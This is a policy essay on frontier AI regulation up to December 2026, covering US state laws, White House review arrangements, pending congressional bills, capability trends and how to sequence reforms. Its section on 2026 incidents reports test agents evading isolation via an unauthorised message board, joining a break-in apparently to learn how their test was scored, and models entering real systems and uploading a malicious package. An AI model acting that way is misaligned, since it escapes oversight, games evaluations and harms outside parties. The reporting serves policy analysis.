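California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on AI developers, the firms that rent them computing power, and auditors. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom also commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which was published in June 2025 and recommended transparency and outside testing of models.

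Wiener came back with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and has barred them from punishing whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost a developer up to 1 million dollars (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

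Outside audits were the hardest requirement to pass. New York's first draft included them, but legislators dropped them after fierce opposition. California added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois then passed SB 315, which Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

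| Bill | Ability to shut a model down | Outside audits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Required | Required | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used them | In force from January 2027 |
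| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Required every year from 2028 | In force from January 2027 |

No disaster or single alarming event prompted these laws. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, but a CSIS analysis that runs through June already described the bill as approved. The sequence resembles the spread of state securities laws after Kansas acted in 1911. A clause that had failed in two legislatures became law in a third within a year, and auditing firms now have a reason to defend it.

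The laws are modest, however. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that the ones that passed match what large companies already do. The laws require a company to write down its safety policy and follow it, but no state official can forbid a release. The Illinois audit requirement goes furthest and is a borderline case of deep reform, because a company must let an outsider examine its conduct.

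A published safety policy protects people only if somebody checks that the company follows it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The size of the reform therefore still depends partly on the officials who interpret it, as it did at the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission after 1964.

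### A voluntary order that companies obeyed

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. According to CSIS, this prompted the Trump administration to consider, for the first time, government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, talked of releasing models only after developers had shown they were safe.

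The order Trump signed in early June was much milder. It invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence, clearance or permit. Just Security, an online law journal, explains that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

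The government also applied pressure through export controls. On 12 June it issued a directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos or Anthropic's newer model, Fable. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The administration partially lifted the ban, and had dropped it by 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

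Meanwhile OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models at first only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

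In August the administration settled the details of its review framework and kept them secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who says it relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". The Center often criticizes Trump, but the June events support its reading, since companies that had just seen Anthropic lose its foreign users had good reason to cooperate.

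If the critics are right, authority over the release of frontier models moved from companies to the White House within about three months, after a warning but without a disaster. That would be a deep reform in practice. It was also another case of conversion. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had listed export regulations and the Defense Production Act among the existing powers most useful for overseeing AI, but concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

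Without a statute, this power is both broad and fragile. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers. A developer cannot easily challenge a standard it has not seen, and a president can drop the arrangement as Trump dropped Biden's order. PYMNTS reported in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden's kind of regulation. Developers who find informal control unpredictable may come to support a licensing law, which is one way this step could lead to the next.

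### The incidents of 2026

The evaluator METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents for their hacking ability and believed it had isolated them from one another, but they had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

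Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

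In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government websites. One of its test models had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

These warnings came close together at several companies, so they were hard to dismiss as one firm's carelessness. That makes them a fair test of whether warnings can lead to new laws.

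### Bills already moving and bills the break-in produced

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to the break-in. It was already working on AI before the break-in, so not every bill since July is a reaction to it.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue would have to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over 1 billion dollars of damage. Violations could cost up to 1 million dollars a day. Later that month a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure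 advanced by House Science* (2026).

On 23 July, while the break-in was in the news, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to the June draft, which suggests it was not a response to the break-in.

The break-in did lead to new proposals. A House bill unveiled the same day would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the incident by seeking to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Senator John Kennedy announced a kill-switch bill for the Senate.

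CSIS had found in June that shutdown requirements had lost support, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Within weeks of the break-in, politicians were proposing them again. Introducing a bill is easy for a politician, though. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees and none had reached the floor. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until safeguards had passed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the November elections "essentially shut". Trump still opposed regulation, and the parties disagreed.

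By December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main additional power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Independent organisations | None; it sets no binding federal safety standards |
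| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast a developer's models gain abilities |

Any of these would be a deep reform. Hashim and colleagues think the options now have "substance and force", but none is close to passing. Only the SAFE draft has support from both parties, and only one Republican backs it. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the odds of a vote, but Trump could veto any bill that passes. Even if the SAFE draft became law, most of its measures would start 18 months later, although the government could order an emergency halt almost at once.

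The executive branch moved faster but asked for less. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*; Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In October, a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports. The task force discussed no new laws at its first formal meeting, and it has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

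In December the six companies each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal safety standards by the end of January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It will put auditors to work about a year before Illinois law requires them, but only the Illinois requirement is enforceable.

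California, meanwhile, sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A judgment that developers are liable for what escaping agents do would be a deep change made by a court, like the European rulings of 1963 and 1964, but it could take years.

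### The fight over state laws

Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to get Congress to override it. In 2025 legislators considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump then signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones.

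The June 2026 draft would have blocked state laws for three years instead of ten, and only laws on how companies develop models. It would have moved the California, New York and Illinois safety duties to the federal level, with state attorneys general still enforcing them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

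The fall from ten years to three to none suggests that the state laws had acquired defenders, but it does not prove that anybody changed their mind, because different politicians wrote these proposals. A state law can also make a federal one more likely, because a company facing several sets of rules may prefer a single standard. The danger for reformers is that if Congress took over the duties for three years and the federal version proved weak, states could not strengthen it in the meantime.

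### The employees' letter and the opposition

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who profit from an industry seldom ask for the means to slow it down, and the companies' chief executives could not dismiss these employees as ignorant of the technology. The employees asked for tools rather than limits, and no law followed. Four months later, the SAFE draft became the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

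*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the staged legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture". The charge is that large companies want rules that will burden their smaller rivals. This has some merit, because the leading developers employ many of the experts who would write any technical standard. But New York's revenue threshold exempts start-ups, so the law burdens the companies that Sacks suspects of wanting it. The charge would be stronger against a licensing law without such an exemption.

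The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects to AI regulation more broadly. Its scholars would generally rather apply existing law to actual harm than write special rules for a technology in advance. California's lawsuit shows that existing law can be applied to at least some AI incidents. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so this approach works best for damage that a court can repair, and poorly for the disasters that worry supporters of licensing.

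### Between countries

No international agreement limits the development of frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments, which CSIS ranks among the lightest of the frameworks it compares. The next summit, in Paris in 2025, became the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. India hosted an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, opened for signature in 2024, gives nobody the power to inspect a frontier developer.

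Rules have spread by copying. CSIS finds the same duties in American state laws, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments: write and publish a safety framework, assess the risks and reduce them. A government can copy a disclosure rule without waiting for others, but a mutual limit on development needs agreement between governments, and the rivalry that Wilkinson and colleagues describe has so far prevented one. Their diagnosis would predict this gap between domestic and international progress.

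### The record

The AI rules that lasted were the ones that legislatures passed. Two presidents governed AI by order, and the orders or controls that applied real pressure were gone within 15 months in one case and 18 days in the other. The statutes are all still in force or due to take effect, but legislators weakened most of them before adoption and later postponed part of the European one. None is old enough to have eroded the way the American banking laws of the 1930s did over decades.

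In the table, the years for the American state laws start with SB 1047 in 2024.

| Step | Mark | Deep reform? | Years | Later reversal, delay or narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration and safety institutes, 2023 | Warning (borderline: none) | No | Under 1 | Institutes renamed in 2025 |
| US executive order, 2023 | Warning (borderline: none) | Borderline | Under 1 | Revoked in 2025 |
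| EU AI Act, 2024 | None (borderline: warning) | Yes | 3 | High-risk duties postponed by a year or more |
| California SB 53, 2025 | None | No, mostly disclosure | 2 | Audit duty dropped before adoption |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | None | No, mostly disclosure | 2 | Audit duty dropped before adoption |
| US executive order and access controls, June 2026 | Warning | In practice, though without a statute | Under 1 | Export controls lifted within weeks; order still in force |
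| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | None | Borderline | 2 | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Warning (borderline: none) | No, voluntary | Under 1 | None |
| Power to block models by statute, US Congress | Not adopted | Would be | 2 so far | Three bills pending in December 2026 |

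## How much time there is and which AI reforms could come first

The AI statutes that governments have adopted since 2023 each took two or three years from the first serious proposal, which is quick by historical standards. In the tables for constitutions, European treaties, finance and welfare, the 24 reforms marked "none" with a known delay took a median of nine years. Only six passed within three years, and five of those added to existing treaties or programmes. The Treaty of Rome and the Single European Act built on earlier European treaties, and the American laws of 1939, 1950 and 1972 enlarged Social Security. Britain's national insurance of 1911 was the only new programme to pass that fast.

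The 16 reforms that followed a crisis had waited even longer, with a median of at least 14 years. The cases are hand-picked, so the medians are rough, but they suggest that reforms adopted after disasters are often old plans, and that people who expect a crisis to bring AI reform still need to write the plan well in advance.

### How fast AI is changing

The evaluator METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks.

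If that rate continued for two years, horizons would grow by a factor of

2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 100

and 27 hours would become about 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. Nine years at the same rate would multiply the horizon about a billion times. Nobody should extend the line that far, but a nine-year wait for a law looks very long beside it.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put two-year growth between 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But at METR's rate, horizons grow 2.3-fold in about four months, so even that error would shift the date at which models reach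 a given horizon by only about four months.

A bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google collected on their own research tasks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's rate, models would make up a 33-fold gap in about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so AI may be improving more slowly at real work than at tests.

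Models also improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train them by rewarding success. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that a tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early rise partly overstates how much they had improved.

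The trend could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

These figures don't measure danger. Someone planning a biological attack might need an AI to answer only a few short questions, while a model that can write software alone for a month may do no harm if its developer contains it. Officials can't get a deadline from METR's chart, but they can use it to estimate how much horizons could grow during a delay. Even at half of METR's rate, horizons would grow tenfold in two years. Most measures in the SAFE draft, the toughest of the three bills before Congress, would start 18 months after it became law. At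 METR's full rate, horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

### Options that may disappear

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Barnett assumes strict restraint, in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that gets round the limit, and inspect one another.

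This regime relies on the fact that training a model takes far more chips than running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Officials can find a building that holds 100,000 chips, but a few chips are easy to hide. Nobody can yet prove to a rival government that every copy of a model is gone. So Barnett thinks control becomes much harder once a developer has trained a dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it.

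Progress in training methods also weakens the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally capable one would need about 11,000 after two years at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. A law that covers only huge training runs might work for years at the slower rate but be useless within two years at the faster one.

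Barnett lists 15 developments and rates how hard each would be to undo. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. A government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Six more are difficult to reverse, such as chips spreading to places that governments can't track. The four reversible ones are mostly political, like company lobbying or a state's refusal to accept inspections, and a government that loses a vote one year can win it the next.

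Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and concludes that governments should act early. This argument is weaker for those who want less than a worldwide limit because, as Barnett notes, rules based on legal liability or company reports do not require monitoring training as closely. But the cheapest measures in the paper, such as finding out who owns large stocks of chips, would help almost any government that later wanted stricter rules.

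### How to choose the order

Barnett suggests starting with the reforms that will soon become impossible. American reformers missed a chance to do this with national health insurance, which would have been easier to create before tax law tied insurance to jobs. But some reforms that are about to become impossible aren't worth doing.

Steps that supply information should also come early, as Popper and Lindblom argued. Anthropic's experience supports this. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, minor requirements can take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list.

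Reforms that other reforms depend on should come first. The euro's founders got this order wrong by sharing a currency before sharing bank supervision. For AI, a government needs people who can test a model before it can sensibly forbid one.

The advice to begin with steps that are easy to reverse rests mainly on theory. In the trial example, voters accepted a reform they would have rejected if they couldn't stop it. The AI record is less encouraging, because President Biden's order was easy to adopt but lasted only 15 months.

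The evidence for choosing steps that create defenders is much better. Social Security and the state securities laws had defenders and lasted for decades, while the 2024 duty to notify people affected by government AI had none and was gone within about a year.

A step is harder to reverse once it has created people who will defend it, which is bad if the step was a mistake. An expiry date three or four years after a rule takes effect is a reasonable compromise. By then officials know something about how the rule works, and the people who benefit from it have had time to organise for the renewal vote.

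Climate policy is a fuller example of sequencing. Economists often recommend starting with a price on carbon. In a 2017 article, Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner pointed out that the European Union and California mostly started instead by supporting renewable energy, which made it cheaper and built up companies with a stake in it, and priced carbon later. Germany guaranteed prices for renewable electricity from 1991, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005.

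In 2018, Michael Pahle and colleagues drew a related lesson from Germany and California. They advise governments to identify the barriers to stricter policy, such as high costs, weak institutions or fear that other countries will not do their share, and choose early steps that lower them. Both articles study places that succeeded, so they can't show how often the method fails. Meckling and colleagues also warn that early support can reward companies too generously and lock in the wrong technology.

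The German example took 14 years, and AI reformers can copy only part of it. Renewable energy replaced coal, but developers have no harmless substitute for a more capable model. The closest equivalent to cheap solar panels would be cheap safety testing. If a licensed laboratory could test a model in a week for a modest fee, developers would lose one of their better arguments against compulsory tests.

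### A worked sequence

The table applies these criteria to five reforms, in the order in which governments could adopt them.

| Reform | What it needs first | Likely blockers | Closest calm precedent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and whistleblower rules | A definition of who must report | Companies guarding trade secrets | California's SB 53 | Nobody checks the reports |
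| A staffed public testing body | Money, experts and access to models | Budget committees | New York's bank inspectors, 1829 | Models outgrow the tests |
| Mandatory audits | Standards and licensed auditors | Developers, as in New York | Illinois's SB 315 | Developers choose lenient auditors |
| Power to block release, with triggers | Test results, a safety standard and a right of appeal | A presidential veto | EU AI Act | Political abuse, or a badly chosen trigger |
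| International agreements | Ways to verify what other countries are doing | The US and Chinese governments | None between rivals on this scale; the Montreal Protocol followed a warning | A secret programme |

The reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois are a good start, but they cover little about hardware. Barnett would have developers report their chip stocks as well as incidents and their models' abilities. Governments could also require new chips to confirm their location before they work, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning it. Legislators could add all this to an existing reporting duty, as they have often done with other schemes. Chip tracking should come early because it may soon become impossible, even though it mainly serves the international agreements that would come last.

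Building a public testing body takes longer than passing the statute that creates it. Suppose the body wants 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, and has two experts attempt each one to measure its difficulty. Those attempts would take 3,200 hours of skilled work before any model is tested. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months, the tasks will soon be too easy and the body will have to write new ones. The American centre, CAISI, already has testing agreements with five developers, so Congress would mainly need to give it a secure legal basis and a budget that grows with the difficulty of the work.

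Unlike a tester, an auditor checks whether a company does what it promised. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR then published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but the study was heavily redacted. An auditor with legal authority could at least show the full version to a regulator. An AI audit law should also license auditors from the beginning, rather than let them supervise themselves, as American accountants did before Enron.

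The power to block a release is the most far-reaching domestic reform and the hardest to pass without a crisis. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute article, notes that any AI bill in the new Congress must survive a presidential veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber to override. A power to block releases only under a set condition may meet less resistance, but legislators would have to choose the condition. For example, an agency might have two independent tests for whether a model could help make a biological weapon, each of which misses 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

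| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models that the agency holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if both tests flag the model | 51% | 1% |
| Act if either test flags it | 9% | 19% |

If a flag means a permanent ban, companies will fight for the rule that requires both tests, and half the dangerous models will get through. If it means a month of further testing, the stricter rule is only a small burden on them. A trigger should therefore lead first to a small, reversible step, and to a ban only after more evidence and a hearing.

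International agreements come last because governments are least likely to adopt them without a crisis, but the groundwork for them has to begin at the same time as the other reforms. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their distrust. Their experts already knew how to count missiles, whereas nobody has a method for monitoring AI chips that a determined government couldn't defeat. Barnett suggests that, in the meantime, the United States and China swap information about their large data centres. The two countries have already set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

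If each of the five reforms took two years and began only after the previous one finished, the sequence would take ten years. Governments can shorten this by preparing all five at once and adopting each when it is ready. They could also pass a later reform early and delay its start, as Congress did with the 1990 Medicaid law.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei recommends a similar order in the June essay, writing that the company supported transparency laws in 2025 because the risks were not yet clear enough to write good rules against them. By June, after the Mythos model had shown how easily AI could find flaws in software, Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. Large models would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed,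 with safeguards against political favouritism.

Amodei's November proposals go further. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, and companies would assess even the models they use only internally (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Amodei also now prefers limits based on what a model can do over limits on computing power. This avoids the problem of falling training costs, but it needs reliable tests of dangerous abilities, which Barnett thinks the field does not yet have.

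The most unusual proposal is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through this cycle only about four times a year, however good AI becomes at research. The limit would hardly affect a company that takes a year to build each model, and would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Without an incident to prompt it, the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Its choice of 14 days is the best evidence for a law, because even the company whose chief executive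 proposed the longer wait would not adopt it alone.

Anthropic has an interest in which rules pass. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, and a rule that slows every developer equally keeps the leaders ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race. In a newsletter about that article, Karpf adds that outside evaluators are not like bank supervisors, as Amodei suggests, because government penalties back up supervisors. That is a fair criticism of the voluntary agreement with METR, but it applies less to the November proposals, which would write the evaluators' role into law.

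In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that a leaked Anthropic draft bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. By the end of November, Amodei wanted a federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. Legislators can judge any proposed rule by whether it binds its proposer, and a power to stop Anthropic's own training runs would clearly bind Anthropic.

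Amodei often compares the agency he wants with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's history is mixed evidence that such reforms can happen without a crisis. Congress let the government license pilots and certify aircraft in 1926, largely because the aviation industry wanted the public to trust it. Congress created the independent agency only in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

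### Too weak or too early

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the November proposals a step in the right direction but far too small. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home cannot provide enough time. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

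If Lifland is right about how long safety will take, a sequence that ends with an international agreement puts the most important step last. But a pause is the step with the least precedent in calm times. Nuclear rivals agreed on serious limits only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Much of the early work is the same whether a government wants to pause AI, slow it or only steer it, because in each case it needs to know who has the chips and how they are using them. Lifland and Amodei could therefore support the same first laws.

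Others think it is too early for strict rules. Londono wants the new Congress to pass light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. The slower progress on real work that Naam describes would strengthen this case by giving legislators more time to learn. This is a good reason to delay detailed safety standards but not reporting rules, which cost little and would show whether Naam is right.

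AI companies disagree about enforcement. On the day Amodei published the November proposals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people, but according to Parekh, they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

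### Reforms that could do harm by halves

A piecemeal reform should leave people better off even if no further reform follows. Reporting rules, whistleblower protection and public testing all meet this standard, but some of the deeper measures may not.

The most worrying partial reform is a power to block releases that doesn't cover internal use. Developers could keep their strongest models inside the company and use them for research, and outsiders could not study them. If Barnett is right that the danger begins when a developer trains the model, such a law might make matters worse while seeming to have solved the problem. Suppose that, compared with no law, it is worth 10 if rules on internal use follow and −5 if they don't. Passing it alone then makes sense only if the chance that those rules follow is above one third. Legislators could avoid this risk by covering internal models from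 the start, as Amodei's November proposals do.

A compulsory wait in only one country would have a similar flaw. It would slow that country's developers while rivals abroad carried on, and opponents could use the lost ground as an argument for repeal. A country that is well ahead can still go first for a while, because a short wait would use up only part of its lead. A weak federal law that overrides state rules could also do harm. If passing an audit protected a company from lawsuits, a lenient audit would be worse than none. Amodei says that following the rules should not shield companies from lawsuits.

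### Job loss

Reforms to deal with large job losses from AI would differ from the safety laws and need not wait for them. The harm would build up over months or years, people would feel it directly, and the remedy is mostly money. The history of welfare states is a better guide to these reforms than the history of banking, because they would give millions of people an entitlement, whereas safety reforms give officials power over a few companies.

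Amodei's June essay sets out measures in rising order of cost. Governments would first collect better data on which jobs AI is replacing. They could then offer employers tax incentives to keep staff, pay for training, and insure wages. Under wage insurance, someone who loses a job paying 60,000 dollars and takes one paying 40,000 would receive the missing 20,000. Covering 500,000 such workers would cost 10 billion dollars a year. If AI permanently reduced the need for workers, governments would have to support a large part of the population, perhaps with a universal basic income.

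The cheaper measures are well suited to adoption without a crisis. Wage insurance can start with one industry or region, and those who receive it will defend it. Legislators can also write a rule in advance that extends it if job losses grow. American law has had a similar rule since 1970, which provides extra weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level.

Paying for long-term support would be much harder. Lindert found that countries with large welfare states raise most of the extra money by taxing wages and consumption. If AI pushed wages down, revenue from those taxes would shrink just as more people needed help. Governments would have to tax companies and capital more heavily, as Amodei proposes, but in the past they have raised taxes on the rich most steeply during wars of mass mobilization.
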